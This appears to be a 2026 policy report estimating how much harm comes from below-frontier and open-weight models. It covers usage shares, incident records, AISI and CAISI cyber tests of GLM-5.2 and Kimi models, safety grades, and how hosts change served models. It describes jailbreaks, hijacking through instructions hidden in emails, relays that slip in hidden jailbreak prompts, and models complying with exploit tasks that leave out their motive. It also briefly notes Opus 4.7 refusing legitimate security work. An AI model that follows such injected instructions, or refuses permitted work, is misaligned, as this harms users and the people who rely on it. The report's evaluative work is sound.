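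Counting tokens also gives heavy weight to agents, which reread the same files and instructions at every step. In November, accounts that behaved like agents sent 79% of OpenRouter's tokens but made 21% of its requests. Agent requests averaged 86,200 tokens in October, compared with about 3,500 for human requests. Agents averaged 112 turns per conversation, while people averaged six. If each turn takes one request, an agent's job uses as many tokens as several hundred human conversations. A company that moved its overnight coding jobs from Claude to DeepSeek could therefore greatly raise the open-weight share of tokens without changing what the public sees.

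OpenRouter's customers are not typical either. Yicai Global's *Chinese LLMs Rank First in Call Volume on OpenRouter* (2026) notes that the data exclude developers' own APIs, cloud platforms, private servers, and consumer apps and websites. Longpre and colleagues add that the service attracts use of models that have no API elsewhere. TBPN Digest's *Chinese open-source models dominate OpenRouter charts* (2026) puts OpenRouter at only 1–2% of the world's tokens. If that rough estimate still holds, the open-weight tokens on OpenRouter are at most 1.6% of the world total, and u depends almost entirely on traffic outside OpenRouter.

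Much of that traffic goes to frontier developers. OpenAI said in October 2025 that 800 million people used ChatGPT each week, and Google said the same month that its Gemini app had 650 million monthly users. Claude is strongest among businesses. Menlo Ventures, an investor in Anthropic, surveyed American companies in late 2025 and estimated that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google together had 88% of the enterprise market for models, while open-weight models had 11%. Longpre and colleagues cite earlier work that similarly found closed models had 80% of usage and 95% of revenue.

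All these figures are at least a year old, and the open-weight share on OpenRouter more than doubled in the following year. Large companies may have switched to open-weight models more slowly than OpenRouter's customers, since they sign long contracts and their lawyers worry about Chinese software, but they have probably switched to some extent. User counts also don't show how much each person uses a chatbot. Someone who asks ChatGPT for one recipe a week counts the same as someone who uses it for hours every day. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic don't offer their chatbots in mainland China, where people use products from ByteDance, Alibaba, DeepSeek and others, so nearly all use in one of the world's largest AI markets is below the frontier.

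| Measure | Open-weight share | Main omission |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens on OpenRouter, late November 2026 | 78% | Consumer apps and developers' own APIs |
| Tokens on Vercel's gateway, August 2026 (Kitson) | 56% | The same |
| Spending on OpenRouter, 2026 | Just over 25% | The same, and models that people run for free |
| Menlo Ventures' enterprise survey, late 2025 | 11% | Consumers, companies outside America, and the past year |

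The range is wide enough to change the answer to the report's main question. If failures are equally severe, the formula in the first section implies that below-frontier systems with an 11% share would have to fail more than eight times as often as frontier systems to cause most of the everyday harm. With a 78% share, they would cause most of it even if they failed only a third as often.

It is probably better to estimate u separately for different kinds of use. For conversations between people and chatbots outside China, the low end of the range seems more plausible, because ChatGPT and Gemini are so widely used. For agents doing routine work, u could be well above half. Counting systems by who designed the product, rather than by which model it uses, would raise u in both cases. Nearly all of OpenRouter's traffic, including its closed-model traffic, comes from software that somebody other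 than the model's developer built or set up. None of the sources measures how much of the world's AI use goes through such products.

### A few large followers and many little-used models

According to Hugging Face's August figures, about 1.5% of the Hub's models took 99.2% of downloads, while 85.6% had fewer than 200 downloads in their lifetime. On average, a model in the top 1.5% had about 8,000 times as many downloads as one outside it. This differs from what people who worry about below-frontier developers often picture, which is thousands of small developers who each have a modest number of users.

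1.5% of the Hub is still about 44,000 models, but downloads are concentrated within that group too. Friedman examined the 3,000 most downloaded models in July 2026 in *Reading Hugging Face's Download Distribution as a Signal About Compute Markets* and found that ten of those models had 24.8% of the 3,000's downloads and 100 had 53.4%. An earlier community post on Hugging Face found that models from 50 accounts received 80% of all Hub downloads.

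Every published count shows that downloads are heavily concentrated in a small share of models, but the exact percentages are not very reliable. The spring review says that the top 200 models, or 0.01% of the total, account for 49.6% of all downloads, and Open Source Initiative's *The AI Era Arcs Toward Openness* repeats the claim. The number appears to come from Longpre and colleagues, but there it describes the 2,875 models that had entered the weekly top 200 at any time in five years. The August figure of 85.6% is also hard to reconcile with their work. It implies that about 426,000 models had reached 200 downloads, whereas they had found 851,000 a year earlier. Lifetime totals cannot fall, so the two analyses must count differently.

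Use on OpenRouter is more concentrated still. In the week to November 22, one DeepSeek model, V4.1-Flash-1017, processed 65 trillion of the platform's 210 trillion tokens, or 31%. The six Chinese models in the top nine together processed 53%, according to Yicai Global. Grouped by original model, the long tail therefore consists mostly of a few large fast followers and a huge number of files that hardly anyone runs. If ten or twenty companies train the models behind most open-weight use, a regulator could affect most of that use by placing duties on those companies, at least where it could enforce them. The Open Source Initiative makes the related point that when so many products reuse a few models, the original developers' design decisions become the defaults in all of those products.

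The versions that people run come from many more people and organisations than the original models do. The August report counted 28,531 conversions of Qwen models to GGUF, a format popular for running models on ordinary computers, and Alibaba's Qwen team had published only 54 of them. A conversion is meant to leave a model's behaviour roughly unchanged, though theCUBE Research advises companies to test compressed versions separately because their security may differ. A derivative model can differ much more from the original, especially if its maker trained it to stop refusing requests.

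A derivative model with few downloads can still cause harm. If it has 150 downloads, all the copies might be unused, or one might power a website with a million visitors. Downloads are concentrated in relatively few models, which shows that most published models have little reach through the Hub. But download counts don't measure how many third-party apps and servers offer the popular models to the public, or what safeguards they use.

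### Who appears in the incident records

The calculation also requires information about failures, which is scarcer than information about use. Several public databases collect reports of harm from AI, including the AI Incident Database, which relies heavily on news coverage. MIT's *AI Incident Tracker* uses a language model to sort this database's reports and charts them by developer. OpenAI has the largest share, at 14%, followed by Meta at 10%.

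The 14% is OpenAI's share of incidents since 2015 whose developer was one of the ten most often named, not of all incidents. The developer is unknown in almost half of all reported incidents, so even if those ten companies accounted for all the rest, OpenAI's share of the total would be about 7%. The true figure is lower because other developers also appear in the database.

The ten-company chart also leaves out everyone with few reports, so it would not show a thousand small app makers with one incident each, however much harm they did together. The data go back to 2015, so many incidents predate modern chatbots. Meta's share may come more from the systems that rank and moderate posts on Facebook and Instagram than from Llama.

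The records are also weak on severity. For MIT's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026), two reviewers with AI research backgrounds independently classified the same ten incidents and rated the severity of ten kinds of harm in each. Their agreement on severity scored 0.31 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. Statisticians conventionally call this level "fair". Several language models' ratings matched the reviewers' final joint ratings at least as closely as the reviewers' independent ratings had matched each other.

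That is encouraging for the automated method, but a low human score is an easy standard to meet, and ten incidents make a very small sample. The pilot tested ratings of severity, regulatory risk, cause and type of harm, but not whether the tracker names the right developer, which a comparison of frontier and below-frontier systems would need.

### Press attention, scale and anonymous scammers

News coverage favours famous companies. A newspaper has good reason to report that ChatGPT gave a teenager dangerous advice, because its readers know the product and may have children who use it. The same advice from an app with 5,000 users may never become news, particularly outside the English-speaking world. MIT found that incidents associated with OpenAI rose dramatically in 2023, after ChatGPT's launch. The numbers of ChatGPT users and of reporters looking for ChatGPT stories must both have grown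 then, and the tracker cannot separate the two effects.

Differences in how widely products are used distort comparisons of their safety, but not estimates of total harm. If OpenAI's products cause more harm because more people use them, that harm belongs in the total. But a product with 100 times as many users as its rival and ten times as many incidents is safer per user, even though it looks ten times worse in the database. Finding k, the relative failure rate, would require dividing each developer's incidents by its use, and, as the preceding pages show, nobody can measure use well.

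Fraud and impersonation probably account for many of the incidents with no known developer. A woman who sends money after hearing her grandson's cloned voice on the phone cannot tell which model produced it, and the police seldom find out. The scammer could have used a frontier company's product, a small voice-cloning service or open weights on a home computer. The last two may be more common among the unknown cases, because a company that controls access to its model can search its records and connect an account to a crime, but it has no such records for a model run on the scammer's own machine. This is an inference from how detection works, and nobody has traced a representative sample of these cases.

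Incident records are also ambiguous when one company builds a product on another's model. If a small company builds a harmful chatbot on an OpenAI model, one report may list the small company, another OpenAI, and a third both. The tracker appropriately labels its chart "Alleged Developers".

Such a record could mislead badly, as the first section's invented example shows. There, frontier systems cause 900 harmful failures in a year and other systems cause 1,000. Suppose the press reports 10% of the frontier failures and 8% of the others, or 90 and 80 reports, and identifies the developer in 80% of the reported frontier cases but only 20% of the others. The database would hold 72 incidents naming frontier developers, 16 naming others and 82 with no known developer. Frontier developers would account for 82% of the named incidents, though they caused only 47% of the failures. The developer would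 be unknown in almost half of the reports, as in MIT's tracker.

These 170 reports alone cannot establish whether frontier systems caused most of the reported incidents. Frontier systems would account for 42% of the reports if every unknown case came from below the frontier, and 91% if every one came from the frontier. At least 86 of the 88 named cases would have to involve frontier developers to establish that frontier systems caused the majority, and the same number would have to involve developers below the frontier to establish the opposite. The reports also exclude failures that no journalist covered.

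Incident databases can therefore neither support nor refute the claim that most risk from deployed systems comes from developers below the frontier. They are good evidence that particular kinds of harm occur, and a single well-documented case can be enough to justify fixing a product. The new state laws will not fill the gap in attribution, because they require only frontier developers to report. As those reports come in, frontier developers will account for a growing share of official records, even if their share of the harm does not grow.

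## Government tests of GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3

Two government bodies have tested the leading Chinese open-weight models: AISI in Britain and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. Because the tests set different models the same tasks, their results can be compared without data on how much people use each model. Calculating failure rates from incident records requires that data. The test results help to estimate the capability lag, which determines how soon a frontier hazard spreads. They also provide evidence about one part of k, the relative failure rate, by showing how readily a model helps with a dangerous request.

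### Measuring ability and safeguards separately

A model may fail a hacking test because it lacks the skill or because it refuses to try. To measure skill alone, the institutes switch off some of the closed models' safeguards. For the ability tests in its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), CAISI tested OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview without their usual filters, though the models still had their trained refusals. For the safeguard tests, CAISI used the public versions of the closed models.

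CAISI downloaded the Chinese models and ran them on its own servers without adding any filters. Anyone who runs the same weights privately should see similar behaviour. CAISI did not test the service run by Z.ai, the Beijing company that makes GLM-5.2. Z.ai could add filters to that service, so its customers might see different behaviour.

To compare models across many benchmarks, CAISI uses item response theory, a method from human examinations. Model i has an ability θᵢ, task j has a difficulty δⱼ, and the chance that the model solves the task is

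pᵢⱼ = 1 / (1 + e^(−(θᵢ − δⱼ)))

CAISI fitted this formula to the results of 35 models on 15 benchmarks, then put ability on a scale where 400 extra points multiply the odds of success by ten. If one model has a 50% chance of solving a task, a model 400 points ahead has a 91% chance. If the weaker model has a 1% chance, the stronger has about a 9% chance. CAISI then calculated the lag by comparing the release dates of models with about the same ability.

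The formula gives each model a single ability score, so it can't represent a model that is good at finding software flaws but bad at exploiting them. The result also depends on which benchmarks are used, and some no longer distinguish between the models. On GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science, GLM-5.2 scored 91.4% and Mythos Preview 92.9%. On PortBench, a private CAISI test in which models rewrite software tools in another programming language, GLM-5.2 scored 41.7% and Mythos Preview 80.1%.

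### GLM-5.2's abilities

Z.ai released GLM-5.2 on June 16, 2026. The company's 2025 revenue was $105 million, below California's $500 million threshold for a large frontier developer. CAISI judged GLM-5.2 probably the most capable open-weight model at its release. It was similar in overall ability to OpenAI's GPT-5.2, released in December 2025, and in cyber ability to Anthropic's Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. GLM-5.2 was therefore about six months behind overall and four months behind on cyber.

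The same assessment includes scores for DeepSeek V4 Pro, another Chinese open-weight model:

| Test (scores in %) | GLM-5.2 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench | 21.4 | No score | 38.1 | 40.7 | 57.2 |
| CTF-Archive Diamond (hacking puzzles) | 39.3 | 32 (estimate) | 48.4 | 70.5 | 65.6 |
| PortBench | 41.7 | 43.8 | 60.7 | 78.0 | 80.1 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (fixing software bugs) | 75.3 | 73.6 | 87.1 | 81.0 | 89.6 |

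DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2 scored within the margin of error of each other on both programming tests. GLM-5.2 appeared to do better on the hacking puzzles, but that lead is less certain because CAISI estimated DeepSeek's score from a subset of the puzzles.

ExploitBench uses 41 real vulnerabilities in V8, the part of Chrome that runs JavaScript. A model gets credit for each stage it reaches, from triggering a crash to running code of its choice. GLM-5.2's score of 21.4% is the share of all possible stages it completed, not the share of vulnerabilities it fully exploited.

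Z.ai placed GLM-5.2's coding ability between those of Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, but on CAISI's private software test the model scored significantly below the older Opus 4.6. The private test is better evidence because developers can train on public benchmarks, deliberately or by accident. Z.ai published no results on hacking ability, resistance to hijacking or safeguards.

### What GLM-5.2 refuses

GLM-5.2's safeguards work much better against some kinds of request than others. CAISI gave it 30 openly malicious requests for help with cyberattacks, and it refused most of them, even when CAISI added the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around refusals). But it never refused when CAISI set it ten ExploitBench tasks, in which it worked as an agent for up to 300 messages.

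The exploit tasks did not state a malicious purpose, and security researchers do the same work to check how serious a flaw is, so complying with these requests is not always a failure. But GLM-5.2's compliance also means its refusals do little to stop a criminal who leaves out the motive.

On sensitive biology questions, GLM-5.2 complied more often and in more detail than the American models, though less often than the other Chinese models in the comparison. CAISI scored whether the model answered and how much relevant detail it gave, but not whether the details were correct, so the results don't show how much the answers would help someone make a weapon.

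GLM-5.2 did much better against hijacking, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an agent reads, such as an email or calendar entry. None of the 31 public attacks that CAISI tried succeeded. CAISI also used an automated system to develop new attacks for each model. GLM-5.2 appeared to resist these for longer than the other open-weight models, but not as long as the American closed ones. Resistance to hijacking protects users who aren't trying to misuse the model. GLM-5.2 may therefore be close to the frontier in how often attackers can hijack it but far from it in how often it helps hackers, in which case one value of k can't describe both.

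The Next Web reports that GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive hacking and dual-use biology tasks set by SaferAI, the nonprofit mentioned in the first section. Claude Opus 4.7 refused so consistently that SaferAI could not finish the hacking test on it. SaferAI's result for GLM-5.2 is compatible with CAISI's seemingly opposite result on 30 malicious requests if SaferAI's tasks, like those in ExploitBench, did not state a harmful purpose. The comparison also shows a drawback of strict safeguards, since Opus 4.7 refused people who had a legitimate reason to ask.

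Chinese developers can evidently train models to refuse when they have a reason to. In an earlier evaluation, CAISI found that Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 Thinking censored its answers heavily in Chinese but relatively little in English, Spanish and Arabic. Graham Webster of Stanford, cited by The Next Web, notes that China's AI rules focus more on political content and social stability than on catastrophic misuse. The weak refusals on hacking and biology therefore probably reflect developers' priorities more than a lack of technical ability, and different rules or customers could change those priorities.

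Stronger refusals would still protect only unaltered copies, so CAISI describes its safeguard results as a lower bound on how easily people can misuse the model. The developer also can't undo the release. AISI calls the risk from open-weight models with dangerous capabilities "persistent and irreversible", because copies can circulate and run on private machines that nobody monitors.

### AISI's estimate of the cyber lag

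AISI measured the lag in July by giving models five attempts at each of 70 short hacking tasks. The tasks ranged from ones a technically minded novice could do to ones that require ten years' experience. At every level of difficulty, GLM-5.2 performed about as well as Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, which were four months older. DeepSeek V4 Pro matched Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

AISI also uses cyber ranges, simulated networks that a model must attack from start to finish without human help. One range, The Last Ones, imitates a company network of about 20 machines. The attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5, a model almost seven months older. AISI combined the two kinds of test to estimate a lag of four to seven months, compared with six to ten months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025.

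The estimate applies only to the best open-weight model. DeepSeek V4 Pro was more than seven months behind the frontier on The Last Ones, where it did worse than Sonnet 4.5, a model seven months older that had not been at the cyber frontier even when new. AISI gives the ranges less weight than the short tasks because it has few of them. A model may also stall halfway through a range because it can't carry out a long plan, not because it lacks hacking skill.

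The open-weight models were cheaper to run. At the developers' advertised prices, a full-length attempt at a range cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. AISI also compared pairs of models on short tasks that both solved every time. Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task and GLM-5.2 cost $6.12, while Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 and DeepSeek V4 Pro cost $0.28. Lower prices let an attacker run many more attacks of the kinds a model can already carry out, but they don't help with steps it can't do.

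AISI ran the open-weight models through other providers, so actual costs may differ from the advertised prices. It made no special effort to get the best performance from them and thinks its results slightly understate their ability. The estimate covers only hacking, and AISI warns against applying it to other capabilities.

### Kimi K3 and its successor

Moonshot AI, another Beijing company, released Kimi K3 on July 16 and planned to publish the weights by July 27. The two institutes tested it together between those dates. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that the model beat GLM-5.2 but was well behind the best American models. On The Last Ones, it reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the leading American models. It completed the whole attack once in ten attempts, while the two most reliable closed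 models completed it six and seven times.

On ExploitBench, K3 scored 32% and GLM-5.2 scored 24%. GLM-5.2 scored 21.4% in CAISI's own assessment, so the two sets of results are not exactly comparable. *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026) gives an average of 76.2% for the top American models. K3 never reached the most serious stage, running code of its choice on the target, whereas the best models reached it for 20 of the 41 vulnerabilities on average. K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of this work.

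The institutes called the assessment preliminary and did not convert it into months. They based K3's overall cyber score on ExploitBench alone, which covers only one skill. The security company Irregular also compared K3 with closed models in *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*. At the end of 2025, every publicly evaluated model scored zero on Irregular's CyScenarioBench, a test of long attacks. Closed models began to solve parts of it in early 2026, and K3 has now done so too. Irregular still found the best closed models clearly ahead on the hardest tests, mainly because they were more reliable over long operations.

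The Decoder suggested that distillation (training a model on another model's outputs) might explain K3's weak exploit scores. The White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, had accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's models. If filters on a closed model block exploit work, a model trained on its outputs will see few examples of that work. Even if this hypothesis is correct, the weakness did not last long.

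Moonshot announced Kimi K3.1 Pro on October 23. Its *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the model as the same base model with much more training on practical tasks. The company said it had removed cyberattack-related material from the training data so that the release would not push the limits of what freely available models can do. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that K3 had solved 33.3% of the tasks in Moonshot's in-house test of exploiting real software flaws. A version of K3.1 Pro trained with that material left in solved 90.5%, and the released version solved 81%.

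The released model failed about twice as many tasks as the version trained on the full data, but the removal reversed only a sixth of the improvement over K3. DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash, already one of the most used models on OpenRouter, scored 85.7% on the same test, according to Moonshot, so the removal did little to limit the capabilities an attacker could download. Removing data before training is still one of the few safeguards that users can't simply switch off after an open release, and it would achieve more if all the leading open-weight developers did it.

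AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), published on December 8, describes tests on three new ranges with stronger security than The Last Ones. Anthropic had released Mythos 5 in June. *Open-Weight Kimi K3.1 Pro Matches Claude Mythos 5 in UK Cyber Tests* (Faisal, 2026) gives the detailed scores. On the first range, a small company network with antivirus software on every machine, K3.1 Pro completed the 23-step attack in three of ten attempts and Mythos 5 in two. On a harder version, where the attacker begins outside the network, K3.1 Pro succeeded once in ten attempts and Mythos 5 never did, though their average performance was similar. A successful K3.1 Pro run cost about $42.

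Ten attempts are too few to establish which model is better. A model that succeeds in three of ten attempts could have a true success rate anywhere from about 7% to 65%, at the 95% confidence level. AISI acknowledges that it could have missed modest differences. It also did not test exploit development, the skill that Moonshot says it reduced, so its result doesn't contradict Moonshot's claim.

K3.1 Pro refused none of the tasks. AISI tested it as released, through an API, so even the hosted service had no filter that stopped the attacks. Mythos 5 was tested with its safeguards disabled, a version that ordinary customers can't get. When K3 came out in July, Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic limited access to Mythos 5 to a small number of companies in its Glasswing programme, which helps makers of critical infrastructure find and fix flaws. People outside that programme had no access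 to an equivalent product before K3.1 Pro.

The cyber lag has changed little since July. K3.1 Pro appeared about four and a half months after Mythos 5, and its weights followed in November. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* uses an Epoch AI index of cyber benchmarks on which the top open-weight model is GLM-5.3, Z.ai's successor to GLM-5.2.

| Open-weight model | Test | Comparable closed model | Lag |
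|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | AISI, short hacking tasks | Opus 4.5 | 5 months |
| GLM-5.2 | AISI, short hacking tasks | Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
| GLM-5.2 | AISI, The Last Ones | Opus 4.5 | Just under 7 months |
| GLM-5.2 | CAISI, overall ability | GPT-5.2 | About 6 months |
| GLM-5.3 | Barry, cyber index | Closed frontier of the time | 6–7 months |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | AISI, new ranges | Mythos 5 | About 4.5 months |

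The level of danger can change even if the lag stays the same. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that AISI had seen, and an open-weight model has now passed or come close to their successor's results on at least some tests. The frontier has also advanced. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra models solved the third new range, Zero Energy, in every run they completed, while neither K3.1 Pro nor Mythos 5 solved it in 12 attempts each. The range has no deliberately planted route for an attacker, and a security review had found none.

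### Grades for nine companies

These tests cover a few models and mostly one kind of misuse. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on large-scale risks from AI, grades companies on a much wider set of practices in its *AI Safety Index*. For the summer 2026 edition, seven experts reviewed evidence on 37 indicators in six areas, including risk assessment, safety frameworks and current harms. They graded each company against absolute standards, and the institute averaged their grades on the US grade-point scale, where an A is 4.0 and a D− is 0.7.

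| Company | Score | Overall grade | Current harms | Safety frameworks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | C+ | B− | B− |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | C | C | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | C | C | C |
| Meta | 1.32 | D+ | D− | C− |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | D− | C− | D− |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | D− | C− | D− |
| xAI | 0.65 | F | F | D |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | F | D− | F |
| Mistral | 0.33 | F | F | F |

The three companies with the strongest closed models have the three highest scores, which supports the view that safety practices are generally weaker below the frontier. But xAI, whose training runs are among the largest in the world by outside estimates, scored below Z.ai and Alibaba, and the institute found no evidence of a meaningful safety team at xAI. It scored 2.01 points below Anthropic, almost as far behind as Mistral, the French company in last place, which scored 2.33 points below. Judging the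 nine developers only by whether they are at the frontier would therefore misjudge several of them.

The ranking also changes with the subject. Z.ai and Alibaba have better grades than Meta for current harms, and lose points mainly because they publish no full safety framework and did poorly on risk assessment. How much that should count depends on what the reader wants to know, since a published framework makes a company easier to hold to account but doesn't directly measure how often its models hurt people. Even the current-harms grade mixes safety benchmarks with watermarking, privacy, military use and incident handling.

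The reviewers chose their own weights, and the institute keeps their individual grades confidential, so outsiders can't check how much they disagreed. Small differences in score mean little. xAI, for example, missed a D− by 0.05 points. Only five of the nine companies answered the institute's survey (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Z.ai), and a company that doesn't answer can lose points for practices it has but doesn't publish. The institute stopped collecting evidence on June 3, two weeks before Z.ai released GLM-5.2. The nine don't include Moonshot or any company that only hosts models or builds apps.

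Even the highest-graded company, Anthropic, got only a C+, and no company got above a D+ for existential safety, which covers plans for controlling highly advanced AI. The institute also reported that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped earlier pledges to unilaterally pause development if their models came close to dangerous thresholds.

### Patches, defenders and time to prepare

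Closed models can be jailbroken too, as defenders of open-weight models point out. FAR.AI, a safety research nonprofit, found hundreds of universal jailbreaks for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and xAI's Grok 4.5, according to The Next Web. A criminal who knows a working jailbreak has little need to download an open-weight model. But the developer of a closed model can patch the weakness, ban the account or withdraw the model. In June, for example, the US Commerce Department ordered the suspension of Anthropic's Fable 5 on national security grounds within days of its public release, according to the Future of Life Institute. A similar order could not have retrieved copies of GLM-5.2 that people had already downloaded.

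A developer can patch a closed model when people report jailbreaks, but if it ignores the reports, the model may be no safer in practice than an open-weight one until the developer acts. The safety advantage of closed models therefore depends partly on the developer's conduct, and xAI and Anthropic differ widely in this.

Open-weight models also have benefits, including helping people defend themselves. AISI points out that users can run them without sending data to the developer and adapt them to particular tasks. Researchers need access to weights for some kinds of safety work, including part of AISI's own. The Next Web reports that Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself during a security breach involving OpenAI. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that systems that stop one attack can fend off millions more. Henry Papadatos of SaferAI thinks this is overstated,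 because a ransomware gang can change its tactics within a week, which is faster than a hospital can adapt.

Both could be right about different organisations. A technology company with its own security engineers can use a new model the day it appears, and may gain more from it than its attackers do. A hospital that depends on old equipment and an outside contractor can't adopt one that quickly. Other developers have begun to offer add-on protection, such as Mistral's Shieldstral, a small open-weight model that screens text and images against written rules. These add-ons help honest hosts but don't stop a person who runs a model in order to misuse it.

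The argument from preparation time is that dangerous capabilities will spread, so what matters is whether defenders can act first. Glasswing is an attempt to use the time before then. Some sceptics think the danger is exaggerated. According to Epoch AI, they point out that GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on a range of cyber benchmarks and that no catastrophe followed its release. That is some evidence against the most alarming predictions. But OpenAI released GPT-5.5 with filters and can monitor its use, so its record is weaker evidence about a model with neither protection. K3.1 Pro is a closer test of the sceptics' argument, but its weights have been public only since November.

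Four to seven months is enough time to fix a flaw in a browser that updates itself, but short for an organisation that must find out which of its machines are vulnerable and get the money to replace them. AISI repeats the British National Cyber Security Centre's advice to invest in basic protections, which should help against K3.1 Pro because the model could not break into the network without known weaknesses. Faisal reports that AISI also expects open-weight models to match the abilities of today's closed frontier models during 2027. GPT-6 Astra has already broken into the network without known weaknesses, although no human or automated defenders were there to respond. If a downloadable model can do the same next year, organisations will need a way to detect and stop intruders already inside their networks, as well as patching known flaws.

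## The same open model served by different hosts

CAISI tested GLM-5.2 on its own servers, but many people use open-weight models through a paid host, whose software and settings affect the answers. CAISI warns that tests through Z.ai's API or third-party hosts might give different results, especially for security and safeguards. Testing a model in one setup therefore doesn't show how it will behave on every service that offers it.

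CAISI ran a version of the model that stores each weight in 8 bits instead of 16, because Z.ai seemed to serve that version to its own customers. To check that the compression did little damage, CAISI reproduced Z.ai's published scores on a science test and a mathematics test. These results are good evidence about the model's abilities but not about its safeguards, since some small models keep their scores after compression yet refuse far fewer harmful requests.

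### How a host changes a model's behaviour

Storing weights in fewer bits, called quantization, saves memory. A model with 70 billion weights takes up 140 gigabytes at 16 bits per weight and about 39 at 4.5 bits. In one common method, software divides the weights into groups of 64 and replaces each weight w with an approximation:

w ≈ s × q + b

Here q is a whole number from 0 to 15, which takes four bits to store. The whole group shares the scale s and offset b, which add half a bit per weight. Each rounding error is small, but together they can change a word early in a reply, and refusals depend heavily on the first few words. A host can also leave the weights unchanged and compress the KV cache, the model's running memory of the conversation.

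Templates also cause differences between hosts. A chat model reads a conversation as one long text, so the host's software must use a template to mark which parts come from the user, the app builder and the model itself. The model works best with the template its developer used in training. *Chasing 100% Accuracy*, from the project behind the vLLM serving program, tells users of Kimi K2 to get copies with templates updated after a certain date. A host with an older copy could have the right weights and still get worse results.

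Agents depend on tool calls, which are structured requests for other software to do something, such as search a calendar or run a program. The host must find each request in the model's output and pass it on in the right format. Moonshot found that wrongly formatted labels on earlier tool calls could lead Kimi K2 to write more bad labels, which the host's software then could not read. Moonshot's own service corrected the labels automatically, but other hosts may not have known they had to. The programmer Simon Willison observes that most laboratories leave quantization and format conversion to the community and other companies, and that tool calling is especially fragile.

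Hosts also limit how much text a model can read or write. If the output limit is too low, a reasoning model may run out of space before it reaches an answer. If the input limit is too low, the model can't use all of a long document.

Finally, a host can add filters or remove protections. *BioSecBench-Refusal* (2026), a test of AI agents on biology tasks, counts the model's own refusals separately from the provider's blocks, because either can stop a dangerous request. *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (2026) warns that an intermediary can weaken safeguards by adding hidden instructions that jailbreak the model. Customers may not know about these changes. *compar:IA* (2026), a paper on the French government's site for comparing models, says that some hosts may serve lower-precision versions without disclosing it.

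### What comparisons of hosts have found

Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, checked 31 commercial endpoints (a particular model at a particular host) for four of Meta's Llama models. They collected replies from nine hosts and from Meta's published weights, then estimated the distance between the two sets:

D = E[k(x, x′)] + E[k(y, y′)] − 2E[k(x, y)]

Here x and x′ are replies from the published weights, y and y′ are replies from the host, and k counts the positions at which two replies to the same prompt have the same character. If the host serves the same model in the same way, its replies should match those from the published weights as often as replies from a single source match each other, and D should differ from zero only by chance.

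The test flagged 11 of the 31 endpoints. Perplexity's endpoints failed every time, and its version of Llama-3 8B differed from Meta's weights about as much as GPT-3.5 Turbo, a different model, did. Only two hosts had disclosed changes that could affect the output, and one of them, Together AI, passed every test. The paper discloses that Liang co-founded Together. A flagged endpoint isn't necessarily worse or less safe, since the test detects any change in the replies. But each audit cost less than a dollar, so cost is not a good reason to leave hosts unchecked.

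Moonshot built a more specific test after users complained about tool calls in Kimi K2. Moonshot AI's *K2 Vendor Verifier* sends each host 4,000 requests and compares the replies with those from Moonshot's own service. It measures whether the model calls a tool in the same cases and whether each call has the right format. The results from November 15, 2025 include the following shares of correctly formatted calls:

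| Host or serving software | Kimi K2 0905 | Kimi K2 Thinking |
|---|---|---|
| Moonshot | 100% | 100% |
| Fireworks | 100% | 100% |
| DeepInfra | 100% | 86.9% |
| Chutes | 96.7% | 83.1% |
| AtlasCloud | 72.4% | 95.7% |
| Together | 72.0% | 84.6% |
| vLLM (software) | 76.0% | 87.2% |
| SGLang (software) | 73.1% | 95.5% |

If 72% of calls are valid and errors are independent, an agent that makes ten calls has less than a 4% chance that all ten are valid, although a well-designed agent can retry. The hosts with the lowest scores on K2 0905 did about as badly as vLLM and SGLang, two free programs that many hosts use, which suggests a shared software problem more than deliberate cost-cutting. DeepInfra and AtlasCloud each did well on one model and worse on the other, so a host's good result on one model is weak evidence of how it will do on another.

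A correctly formatted tool call can still be a mistake. All of Groq's K2 0905 calls were correctly formatted, but Groq's version differed too much from Moonshot's in when it called tools. Moonshot measured this with an F1 score, which combines the share of a host's calls that matched Moonshot's and the share of Moonshot's calls that the host also made. Because the model's replies are partly random, Moonshot's own service averaged 84% when tested against itself. Moonshot therefore accepted scores above 80%, and Groq scored 69.5%. Independent tests would also be useful, because Moonshot competes with these hosts and uses its own service as the standard.

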